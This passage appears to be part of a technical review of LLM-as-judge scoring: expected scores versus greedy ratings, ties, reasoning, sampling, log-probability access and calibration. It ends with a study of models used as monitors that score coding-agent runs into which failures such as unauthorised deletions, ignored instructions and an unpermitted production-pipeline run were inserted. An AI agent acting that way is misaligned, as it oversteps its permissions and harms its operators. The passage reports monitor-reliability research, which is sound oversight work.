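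Llama's expected score could be 32 percentage points more accurate than its greedy rating or 13 points less accurate, depending on how much credit ties get. A tie should get half a point if someone has to choose one of the two responses, because a tie leaves them to choose at random. Breaking ties at random gives the same accuracy on average but adds noise. With 1,132 comparisons, 45% of them tied, the random choices alone give the accuracy a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

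The half point for ties can also raise a bad judge's score. In pairwise ranking with reasoning, Mistral's greedy verdicts scored 51.0% on the hard-chat category, while its mean scored 39.3%. The greedy verdicts probably contradicted each other often when the two responses swapped places, and each contradiction counted as a tie. Averaging the probabilities turned many of those ties into wrong answers.

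Measuring accuracy also gives an advantage to scores that don't tie. Wang and colleagues left out the MT-Bench comparisons on which people disagreed, so a tie was never the correct answer. Their squared-error results don't have this limitation.

### Squared error and risk-averse scores

For squared error, Wang and colleagues turned each pair of score distributions into a prediction between −1 and 1. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent draws from the two distributions and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the prediction based on the mean is

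$\frac{E(X_1 - X_2)}{E|X_1 - X_2| + \sigma(X_1 - X_2)}$

They then rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. For responses A and B in the first section, whose expected scores were 7.55 and 7.00, the result is 0.62, a slight preference for A. The squared error is 0.14 if people prefer A and 0.39 if they prefer B. Predicting a tie gives 0.25 either way, so 0.62 is the better prediction only if A has more than about a 56% chance of being preferred. Under accuracy, this slight preference would score the same as complete certainty.

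The expected score also did better on this measure, which allowed a tie to be the right answer. On MT-Bench, where the target was now the average vote over all 1,814 comparisons, its squared error was 0.097 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.145 for the greedy rating. For Llama, the figures were 0.104 and 0.142.

Wang and colleagues also tried other ways to reduce a distribution to a score or to compare two of them. These are the RewardBench results for pointwise scoring without reasoning:

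| Method | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o squared error | Llama accuracy | Llama squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rating | 84.0 | 0.118 | 72.2 | 0.192 |
| Median | 84.6 | 0.112 | 73.6 | 0.191 |
| 1st percentile | 84.3 | 0.116 | 76.0 | 0.183 |
| Expected score, rounded | 85.2 | 0.109 | 75.0 | 0.186 |
| Expected score | 88.0 | 0.102 | 79.3 | 0.155 |
| Risk-averse mean | 88.4 | 0.100 | 79.9 | 0.152 |
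| Probability of superiority | 87.8 | 0.096 | 78.9 | 0.161 |

The first four methods give each response a whole number, so they can often produce ties. The other three give finer comparisons, and all three were more accurate. Probability of superiority is the chance that a rating drawn for one response is higher than a rating drawn for the other, minus the chance that it is lower. For A and B, it is 0.525 − 0.1875, or about 0.34.

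Two of the methods are risk-averse. The 1st percentile gives a response a low score if the judge assigns even a 1% probability to that score. The risk-averse mean subtracts the lower semi-deviation, $\sqrt{E[\max(\mu - X, 0)^2]}$, which measures how far the distribution extends below its mean $\mu$, from that mean. This lowers the score of a response that is equally likely to be rated 1 or 9 from 5 to about 2.2, but doesn't change the score of a response that is certain to be rated 5.

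On RewardBench, the risk-averse mean beat the ordinary mean by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama. On MT-Bench, it gained 0.2 points with one model and lost 0.1 with the other. These differences are too small to justify choosing the risk-averse mean in general. It is also designed for scales on which high scores are good. A cautious monitor that gives high scores to harmful outputs would have to adjust its scores upwards instead, and Wang and colleagues did not test this.

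### Nine points or ninety-nine

Wang and colleagues repeated the pointwise experiment with scores from 1 to 99, and the finer scale did not consistently reduce ties. On RewardBench, without reasoning, the share of comparisons in which greedy ratings tied rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o and fell from 35% to 24% for Llama. Many permitted scores went almost unused. When GPT-4o rated MT-Bench answers with reasoning, it gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 0.036 each, compared with 0.002 for scores one step away from a multiple of 5.

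Rounding the expected score to the nearest whole number worked much better on the long scale. The tie rate fell from 16% to 3% for GPT-4o and from 26% to 7% for Llama. Accuracy rose to 86.5% for GPT-4o and 78.5% for Llama, close to the 86.7% and 79.3% for unrounded expected scores on the same scale. Anyone who needs whole numbers can therefore keep most of the benefit of expected scores by using a long scale and rounding.

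The longer scale did not improve the expected score itself. Llama's accuracy stayed at 79.3%, and GPT-4o's fell from 88.0% to 86.7%. OpenAI's interface returned only the top 20 tokens, and without reasoning, the scores among those tokens accounted for an average of 88% of GPT-4o's probability on RewardBench. The missing 12% may explain part of GPT-4o's fall in accuracy.

### Reasoning before the score

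Written reasoning made the score distributions narrower. In pointwise scoring on RewardBench, it reduced the average standard deviation on the nine-point scale from about 0.8 points to about 0.3 for GPT-4o, and from about 0.8 to about 0.5 for Llama. A narrower distribution brings the mean closer to the greedy rating, so using the expected score makes less difference.

In the two scoring formats, expected scores were also more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. Removing reasoning from pointwise scoring raised the four judges' average RewardBench accuracy by 6.5 points for the expected score and 1.4 points for the greedy rating. Reasoning usually helped in pairwise ranking, however, except for GPT-4o on RewardBench. Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4% when it named the better response without reasoning first.

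Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging It, Washing It*, found the same difference between ratings and pairwise comparisons on a very different task. GPT-4o-mini scored the climate disclosures of 1,416 European companies, 147 of which were on the disclosure organisation CDP's list of climate leaders. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measured how well the scores separated the listed companies from the others. It is the largest gap, at any cutoff, between the shares of the two groups that score above it. Asking for a short explanation first reduced the statistic from 0.44 to 0.39 for ratings from 1 to 5, and raised it slightly, from 0.44 to 0.45, for pairwise comparisons.

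The statistic was 0.39 for the single scores that the judge wrote and 0.44 for the expected scores. Some of this gain may come from the measure, because a written score from 1 to 5 allows only four useful cutoffs and an expected score allows many more. For most companies, the judge put nearly all of its probability on one score, so most expected scores were close to whole numbers.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports a result in the same direction, but only for written scores. It used a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to rate texts from 0 to 2, and the ratings agreed better with human annotations when the model gave the score before the explanation. Giving the score first also let the researchers skip the explanation, which cut the output from about 150 tokens per rating to 10.

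The evidence against reasoning covers only short explanations. Wang and colleagues used one reasoning prompt per format and one reasoning text per item, and they did not test longer deliberation or averaging over several reasoning texts.

### Twelve judges, ten samples each

Wang and colleagues compared expected scores with greedy ratings, but many programs use a sampled rating. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how stable sampled ratings are. They took 5,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, from a public preference dataset. Twelve open-weight judges rated the responses one at a time, with ten ratings per response at temperature 0.7.

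The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 70B, gave their most frequent score 70% to 80% of the time. Llama 8B and Prometheus-2 did so only 40% to 50% of the time. The ratings would probably have varied more at temperature 1 than they did at 0.7, which shifts probability towards the most likely score.

Girrbach and colleagues then compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences in two ways. Strict agreement requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one, and lenient agreement also accepts a tie. The difference between the two is the tie rate:

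| Judge and scale | Strict | Lenient | Tied | Ties earn half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 92.6% | 42.5% | 71.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 88.3% | 27.1% | 74.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 85.9% | 69.0% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 68.1% | 33.8% | 51.2% |

Lenient agreement counts ties as correct, so a judge can raise it by giving every response the same score. InternLM had a lenient agreement of 85.9%, but it put the two responses in the right order for 16.9% of the pairs and in the wrong order for 14.1%, and tied the rest. With half a point per tie, it scored 51.4%, barely better than guessing.

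The ten-point scale produced fewer ties than the five-point scale but ordered the responses only slightly better. Averaged over the twelve judges, the tie rate fell from 53% to 36%, but the half-point accuracy rose only from 60.4% to 61.0%. The longer scale broke ties correctly only slightly more often than chance, whereas Wang and colleagues found that expected scores did so about 60% to 70% of the time on the nine-point scale.

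### Expected scores, yes-probabilities and probes

Girrbach and colleagues compared the written ratings with three numbers taken from inside the judge. One was the expected score on a scale from 1 to 10. Another was the probability of "yes" when the prompt asked whether the response was good. The third came from a probe, a small classifier that they trained to predict quality from the judge's activations, which are the internal numbers the model computes on its way to the next token. These are the average accuracies on ten sets of response pairs:

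| Judge | Written rating | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

For the first three judges, the expected score outperformed the written rating by 4 to 6 points. It was also better at ranking many responses to the same prompt. In a test with responses from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts, Llama's rank correlation with GPT-5-mini's ranking rose from 0.30 for written ratings to 0.45 for expected scores, and Selene's rose from 0.40 to 0.48. This test measures agreement with another model rather than with people.

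Girrbach and colleagues broke ties between written ratings at random. They consider this generous to the written ratings, because a judge that is right on 40% of pairs, wrong on 10% and tied on 50% scores 65%. But someone who has to choose one response, and chooses at random when the judge ties, would also be right 65% of the time.

Random guessing would score about 50%, so Prometheus's 0% in the table must mean that the evaluation counted missing or identical scores as wrong. Girrbach and colleagues explain that the model did not follow the prompts. But when Wang and colleagues prefilled the start of the reply, a model from the same Prometheus 2 release gained 9 points from using its expected score. The 0% therefore probably comes from reading the probabilities at the wrong position in the reply, and it is weak evidence about what those probabilities contain.

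Qwen3's expected scores were 10 points less accurate than its written ratings, and in the 22-response test their correlation with the reference ranking was slightly negative (−0.15). Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to badly calibrated output probabilities. Another possible cause is that their formula for the expected score does not divide by the total probability of the permitted scores, so a response's score falls when Qwen3 is more likely to begin its reply with something other than a number. Qwen3's yes-probabilities and probe worked well, so the model did contain usable information about quality.

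The yes-probabilities had a different weakness, in that most of them were close to 0 or 1. They still ordered pairs of responses fairly well, but their average correlation with graded ratings was only 0.52 or 0.53 for Phi-4, Llama and Selene, compared with 0.59 to 0.64 for expected scores. Such scores can be shifted and rescaled freely, as noted in the paper. That doesn't solve this problem, because the scores near 0 and 1 stay just as crowded relative to the rest.

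Probes worked even for Prometheus, but they need labelled pairs for training and access to the model's activations. Their results also varied widely between datasets. Phi-4's probe, trained on the public preference data, reached 88% on JudgeBench, compared with 69% for the expected score. On RewardBench, the probe reached 76% and the expected score reached 89%. Girrbach and colleagues also saw considerable variation between training runs.

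### Where a greedy rating does as well

Expected scores improve little on single ratings when ties are rare or do little harm. In pairwise scoring, where the judge rates both responses in one prompt, GPT-4o's RewardBench accuracy without reasoning was 87.4% with greedy ratings and 87.6% with expected scores. On MT-Bench, Llama's greedy ratings were slightly better than its expected scores (82.4% against 81.2%).

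In listwise ranking, where GPT-4o ordered six or seven responses within one prompt, the greedy and probability-based orders also showed no consistent difference in accuracy. When GPT-4o wrote the list directly, the greedy order scored 86.8% on MT-Bench and the probability-based order 85.9%. The probabilities still gave a lower squared error (0.133 against 0.168) because they distinguished close comparisons from clear ones.

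The pairwise ranking results in the 120 comparisons need a qualification. Wang and colleagues took a greedy verdict from each order of presentation and then combined the two, but for the mean they averaged the probabilities from both orders first. If a judge prefers response A with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the two verdicts contradict each other and make a tie, but the average is 0.65 in favour of A. In a separate test in which Llama could also declare a tie, combining its greedy verdicts gave 56.7% on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities first and then taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%, almost the same as the mean's 73.2%. So the gain in this test came from combining the two orders before choosing a verdict, which still required the probabilities.

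Probabilities can also make pairwise results worse. *Who can we trust?* (2026) ranked dialogue responses by fitting Bradley–Terry models to either the judges' pairwise choices or their probabilities. With Phi-3.5-mini as the only judge, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.432 for choices and 0.358 for probabilities. With Llama-3.1-8B alone there was almost no difference, and with all judges combined probabilities did slightly better (0.585 against 0.573).

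Girrbach and colleagues also found that written ratings correlated with graded reference ratings about as well as expected scores did. Phi-4 had an average correlation of 0.59 with either method, Llama had 0.61 with written ratings and 0.60 with expected scores, and Selene had 0.63 and 0.64. The reference ratings were five-point ratings or averages of them, so they also contained many ties. Ordinary correlation also doesn't specially penalize a tie between two responses of slightly different quality.

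Two ways of reading a judge's verdict can be similarly accurate but differ in position bias. Villuri and colleagues found that taking a pairwise verdict from the first token's probabilities instead of from the finished reply changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. But on the 924 pairs where the judge did not open with a verdict, when the responses were swapped, the first-token verdict favoured the same position 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the verdict from the finished reply. Measuring the judge's position bias from the first token would therefore have greatly overstated it.

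### Tests on newer judges

Newer small models show the same general pattern. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested six open-weight judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B and a Ministral model from December 2025. They tried five scales, from 1–3 up to 1–100, on several tasks. Expected scores had a higher rank correlation with human ratings than greedy scores in most valid runs. No scale was best throughout. They excluded runs in which a method gave every item the same score, because rank correlation is then undefined. This probably favoured greedy scoring, which is much more likely to give every item the same score.

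The same researchers trained a small model to combine the six judges' outputs and varied its inputs. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.263 with greedy scores alone, 0.310 with expected scores alone, and 0.367 with both. Adding other summaries of the score distributions raised it only to 0.378, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two scores therefore already contained most of the useful information in the probabilities.

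*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) provides the main evidence against expected scores on newer large models. Hsiao compared G-Eval's expected score with a written confidence from 0 to 100 on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In the prompt for the written confidence, Hsiao warned the judge that it had been overconfident and asked it to argue for both answers before deciding. The judges rated summaries for consistency, coherence and relevance, and human experts agree more on some of these criteria than on others. On the two GPT-5 models, the written confidence depended less on how well the experts agreed. Its correlation with expert ratings also improved steadily from one GPT generation to the next, while the correlation for G-Eval's score fluctuated.

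This does not show that a greedy rating is now better than the mean of the same distribution, because the two methods used different prompts and only one prompt included the warning and the debate. A method can also depend less on expert agreement without being more accurate, and Hsiao estimated that dependence from only three criteria.

Hsiao's other experiments raise doubts about how far the older findings on reasoning still apply. When Hsiao added the warning and the debate to a plain confidence prompt, models from early 2025 or before lost a significant amount of accuracy in fact-checking tasks. Later models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, lost little. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning often did harm, but the judges for which they found this all belong to the older group or are smaller models from the same period.

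People outside the developer can't run the comparison directly on many of the strongest models because they can't get the log-probabilities it needs. According to Hsiao, Claude models have never returned log-probabilities, and Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.1 Pro. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tests judges of misaligned answers, had to exclude several OpenAI models for the same reason. The original GPT-5 models returned no log-probabilities, and GPT-6 Astra rejected the request. Later GPT-5 versions returned at most five tokens per position, which can cover a five-point scale but not a longer one.

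## Repeated sampling when token probabilities are missing or uninformative

A program that can't get log-probabilities can still estimate a judge's expected score by sampling several ratings and averaging them, as Liu and colleagues did with 20 ratings per text from GPT-4. If the judge reasons before it scores, repeated runs are useful even when log-probabilities are available, because the probabilities at the score position depend on the reasoning it wrote in that run.

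### One expected score for each reasoning text

Tong, He and colleagues (2025), in *G-VEval*, adapted G-Eval to captions for images and videos. Their judge, GPT-4o, wrote a detailed reason and then a score from 0 to 100, and they computed the expected score from the log-probabilities of that score. This gives the expected score for one reasoning text. The full expected score averages over all the texts that the judge could have written. If $R$ is the reasoning text and $S$ the score, then

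$E[S] = \sum_R p(R)\, E[S \mid R]$

A judge could write far too many different texts for a program to add up this sum, so it has to sample some of them. The variance of a sampled rating shows how much error remains after one text:

$\text{Var}(S) = E_R[\text{Var}(S \mid R)] + \text{Var}_R(E[S \mid R])$

The first term, the within-text variance, is the average spread of the score distribution once the reasoning is fixed. The second, the between-text variance, measures how much the expected score changes from one reasoning text to another.

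Suppose that the score distribution for response A in the first section came from a judge that reasons before scoring. In half of its runs it notices a flaw in the response, and in the other half it doesn't:

| Reasoning text | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Expected score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the flaw | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 6.90 | 0.29 |
| Misses the flaw | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8.20 | 0.36 |
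| All runs together | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 7.55 | 0.75 |

The within-text variance is the average of 0.29 and 0.36, or about 0.33. The two expected scores each lie 0.65 from 7.55, so the between-text variance is 0.65², or about 0.42. Reading the log-probabilities after one text removes only the within-text variance. The result is either 6.90 or 8.20, with a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 0.86 for a single sampled rating.

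A narrow score distribution after one reasoning text doesn't show that the judge would give a similar score on another run. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning narrowed the distributions, but they used only one reasoning text per item, so they couldn't measure how much variance had moved from within texts to between them. A program with access to log-probabilities can measure both variances by running the judge several times on a sample of items. For each item, it averages the variances of the score distributions to get the within-text variance and takes the variance of their means to get the between-text variance.

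Tong and colleagues measured the between-text variance on a set of image captions and found 0.0144 for scores from 0 to 100 and 0.0087 for ratings from 1 to 5. They considered this small enough to use a single reasoning text in their other experiments. A variance of 0.0144 is a standard deviation of 0.12, which is negligible if the unit is one point on the 100-point scale but amounts to 12 points if they divided the scores by 100 first. The between-text variance could also be much larger for a judge that reads a long agent run instead of a short caption, because the judge has more chances to notice something on one reading and miss it on the next.

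### How many ratings an average needs

A rating sampled at temperature 1 is an unbiased estimate of the expected score, so the average of many such ratings approaches the expected score. If the program discards replies without a valid score, the average of the rest estimates the expected score renormalised over the permitted scores, and the share of discarded replies estimates the probability outside the permitted scores.

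The standard error of an average of $n$ independent ratings is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one rating. For response A, with a standard deviation of 0.86, this gives:

| Ratings averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many ratings. If the program can read log-probabilities after each reasoning text, only the variance between texts contributes to the error, and a standard error of 0.1 takes 43 runs of the judge instead of 75. For a judge that doesn't reason, one call with log-probabilities gives the expected score with no sampling error.

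Ranking two responses can take fewer ratings than measuring each score precisely. The expected scores of responses A and B differ by 0.55, and the difference between one rating of each has a standard deviation of 1.20. With ten ratings per response, A has the higher average about 93% of the time, counting ties as half. About 26 ratings per response would raise this to 99%. Responses with closer expected scores need many more, since halving the gap quadruples the number. (A program can save calls by re-scoring only tied items, an option that the section on audit budgets takes up.)

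Sampling works worst for small probabilities, which can matter a lot in monitoring. If a judge gives a 3% chance that an output is harmful, 20 yes/no verdicts will all be "no" 54% of the time. The log-probability would show the 3% in one call, if the judge gives its verdict without reasoning first.

Each extra rating also repeats most of the cost of the first. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, describes a setting that returns several replies to one prompt, but newer models don't support it, so ten ratings from them require ten requests. OpenAI also bills a reasoning model's hidden reasoning as output, and each rating requires new reasoning. Prompt caching, which lets a service reuse its work on an identical prompt, reduces the cost of rereading a long item but not of the new reasoning.

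### Temperature and other sampling settings

Lowering the temperature makes the ratings agree more, but it also moves their average towards the greedy rating. For response A, the average falls only from 7.55 at temperature 1 to 7.50 at 0.5, then to 7 at temperature 0. The effect is larger for a lopsided distribution. Suppose a monitor scoring an output for harm gives 80% probability to a score of 1 and 20% to a score of 9, so the expected score is 2.6. At temperature 0.5, the probability of a 9 falls to about 6% and the average to 1.5. Taking more ratings at this temperature gives a more precise estimate of 1.5 rather than of 2.6.

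For a judge that reasons, temperature also affects every token of the reasoning. A low temperature makes the judge repeat its most typical line of reasoning, so the runs can agree and still miss concerns that the judge would have raised in some runs at temperature 1.

A related setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. With top-p at 0.95, a judge that gives its least likely score a 3% probability never outputs that score. Top-p must therefore also be 1 for the average to be unbiased.

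Some services no longer let programmers choose the temperature or top-p. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* instructs developers to leave out both settings, and Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that the model no longer supports custom values for either. Averaging repeated ratings from these models still estimates the service's average score, but whether that equals the expected score at temperature 1 depends on settings the programmer doesn't control.

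### Which models return log-probabilities

OpenAI's interface still has a setting for log-probabilities, with up to 20 alternative tokens per position, according to the same reference page. Most of the company's newest models don't accept it. As of late November 2026, OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting from requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, neither of which can run without reasoning. For the earlier GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove it unless reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that these three return log-probabilities when reasoning is off.

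The GPT-5 models appear to follow the same rule, but the evidence comes mostly from users. According to OpenAI, the original GPT-5 has no "none" setting for reasoning. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted the error that models without that setting return, which is that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Another user got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 by switching reasoning off.

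On the last three, however, asking for two or more alternatives per position caused a server error. A later request for 20 alternatives, reported in the same thread, succeeded on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the release dates as March 5 for GPT-5.4 and March 17 for GPT-5.4 mini, so users ran these tests in the spring of 2026 or later. A program that gets only the log-probability of the score the judge wrote can't compute an expected score, because it lacks the probabilities of the other scores.

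Log-probabilities can also be missing because of the output format. In the forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned an empty list of log-probabilities when the request forced the reply into a fixed data format, while GPT-4.1 returned them in the same format. Developers often use fixed formats to make a judge's scores easy to extract, so they are likely to request log-probabilities with one.

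Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide for users of its Vertex AI cloud service, documented log-probabilities for Gemini models, with 1 to 20 alternatives per position. Users later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had stopped returning log-probabilities overnight. By August 2026, J_Kvt had received a reply in another post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended.

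The following table combines the documentation with these reports:

| Models | Log-probabilities | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No | OpenAI documentation |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI documentation |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | With reasoning off | Implied by OpenAI documentation |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | With reasoning off, with some errors | User tests |
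| Original GPT-5 | No | User report |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes | Published experiments, user test |
| Gemini 3 models | No | Forum reply and user reports |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Conflicting reports | User reports |
| Claude models | No | Hsiao's paper |

J_Kvt found that log-probabilities still worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a user in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* received an error that they were not enabled for that model. Access can evidently change without much warning, so a developer whose monitor relies on log-probabilities needs to keep testing the exact model and settings. An open-weight judge avoids this problem because the developer runs it and can read the whole distribution.

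When reasoning is off, a developer can ask the judge to write an explanation before the score, as Tong and colleagues did, and then read the score's log-probabilities. This restores some of the benefit of reasoning, but the score again varies from one sampled explanation to another.

### How preference tuning sharpens the probabilities

Even when a service returns log-probabilities, they may be a poor measure of the judge's uncertainty. A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a large body of text. If "yes" is the right continuation in 70% of the cases that the model can't distinguish, it minimises its average loss by giving "yes" a probability of 70%. Developers then usually apply preference tuning, which trains the model to write responses that people, or a reward model that imitates them, prefer. This changes how much training rewards the model for spreading its probability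 across different tokens.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the same group of cases, "yes" is correct 70% of the time and "no" 30%. A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.58, while one that always answers "yes" gets 0.70. Training on this reward alone would push the probability of "yes" to 100%.

Developers commonly limit the change with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $p_0(y)$ is the starting probability of an answer $y$, $r(y)$ its average reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best distribution is

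$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, \exp(r(y)/\beta)$

For two answers, this adds the difference in their rewards, divided by $\beta$, to the log-odds. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the log-odds of "yes" rise from 0.85 to 4.85, and its probability rises from 70% to 99.2%. A 60% probability would become 91.7%. The first case still ranks above the second, but both probabilities greatly overstate how often "yes" is right.

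This account is simplified, since preference tuning mostly uses ordinary replies and may affect a judge's score tokens only indirectly. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described an effect in the expected direction. Before post-training, the model's probabilities on a set of multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. Post-training, which included preference tuning, made the match worse. That test covered one older model and did not involve rating text.

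In later experiments by Gulati and Wunder and by Girrbach and colleagues, most of the judges' yes/no scores were close to 0 or 1, which is consistent with sharpening. Neither result shows that preference tuning is the cause, because easy questions also produce extreme probabilities, and separating the two explanations would require testing the same model before and after tuning.

Sampling doesn't recover information that sharpening has reduced to small differences in probability. In the example above, ten yes/no verdicts on each case would all be yes for both cases 39% of the time, whereas log-probabilities would immediately separate 99.2% from 91.7%. So for a sharpened judge that answers directly, log-probabilities are more useful than a modest number of samples, even if they are badly calibrated. Further samples are more useful when the judge's reasoning text has already stated a conclusion.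 The score then follows almost automatically and its token probability is close to 1. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the reasoning texts of different runs, which only further runs can reveal.

A program can partly undo sharpening by dividing the log-probabilities by a temperature above 1 and renormalising. This restores the original distribution exactly if the tuning acted like a lower temperature, but the developer needs items with known outcomes to estimate the right temperature. On a yes/no question, the adjustment doesn't change how the items rank by score.

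### Sixteen judges of coding-agent runs

All of these methods estimate the average score one judge would give. If the judge is systematically too lenient or too severe, even a precise average will be too. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies risks from AI systems, tested how much this matters by having 16 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score 2,904 runs of AI coding agents for severity, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm).

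The runs came from real coding sessions, some internal and some from the public dataset SWE-chat. Another model edited a failure of a chosen type and severity into each session, and a filter removed implausible results. The five types of failure were exposed passwords or keys, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions, and a broad category of safety and security problems. Each judge received the whole run and a rubric for the type of failure it should look for, but no information about what the editing model had inserted or where.

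Apollo Research compared the written scores with reference scores using Spearman correlation and mean absolute error. Spearman correlation measures how closely a judge's ranking of the runs matches the reference ranking, which is enough for someone who wants to inspect the worst 50. Mean absolute error is the average difference in points between the written and reference scores, which matters if every score above a fixed level triggers a review.

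The judges had different habits. Claude models tended to give lower scores and Gemini 2.5 Flash higher ones, and some judges scored mild failures too high and severe ones too low. Two runs illustrate the differences:

| Judge | Agent ran a production pipeline without permission | Agent saved a token that is public by design |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
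| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation in the first run but discounted it because the pipeline had finished without errors and the system was internal. In the second run, GPT-5.5 identified that the token gave little access but still scored it 7. More samples are unlikely to correct a score that results from how a model weighs the facts.

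### Why a second model helps more than a second run

Apollo Research found that averaging scores from different models consistently beat running one model repeatedly, especially on absolute error. Resampling barely reduced error for most models. It helped mainly smaller judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, whose scores varied more between runs. Even for small judges, using the second call for a different model was better in almost all cases.

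The reason follows from how errors average. If a judge's expected score for an item is off by a bias $b$, the mean squared error of an average of $n$ of its ratings is

$b^2 + \sigma^2/n$

Suppose the judge's bias is one point and $\sigma$ is 0.86, as for response A. A single rating has a root-mean-square error of 1.32 points. Averaging ten ratings reduces the error to 1.04, and averaging more cannot bring it below 1. If a second judge with the same $\sigma$ has a bias of minus one point, averaging one rating from each judge gives an error of 0.61. If the second judge is also one point too high, the error is 1.17, the same as for two ratings from the first judge.

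The benefit of averaging judges' scores depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. Apollo Research measured this by subtracting each judge's score from the reference and correlating the differences. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. If two judges' errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.78, averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 6%, compared with 19% at a correlation of 0.30.

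The best combinations of two or three models always included models from more than one company. Opus 4.8 alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the reference. Adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.91, with an absolute error of 0.85 points, and then adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the correlation to 0.92. These gains are small, and they are probably overestimated because Apollo Research chose the best combinations on the same runs that it used to measure them.

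Averaging can also make an individual score worse. In the table above, the average score from Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 for the unauthorised pipeline is 6, which is closer to the reference score of 8 than Opus's score is. For the public token, GPT-5.5's score of 7 raises the average to 3.7, which is further from the reference score of 2 than Opus's score is.

Mixing models can be cheaper than using one strong judge. Apollo Research reported that one score from Opus 4.8 cost $0.42, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano together cost $0.044. Averaging the scores of two cheap models often beats a single run of an expensive one. Ten scores from Opus 4.8 would cost about $4.20, or somewhat less with caching, for little improvement.

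### What thinking added

Each judge scored the runs twice, once with its built-in thinking at a high setting and once with thinking off. Thinking can't be turned off completely in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, so those judges ran at the minimum setting instead. Thinking raised the Spearman correlation of small judges by 0.06 to 0.09. Without thinking, the correlation was 0.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.72 for GPT-5.4 mini.

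The strongest judges improved only slightly. Opus 4.8's correlation rose by 0.012, and its absolute error fell from 1.00 to 0.88 points. GPT-5.5's error fell by 0.05 points with no clear gain in correlation, and each score cost an extra $0.10.

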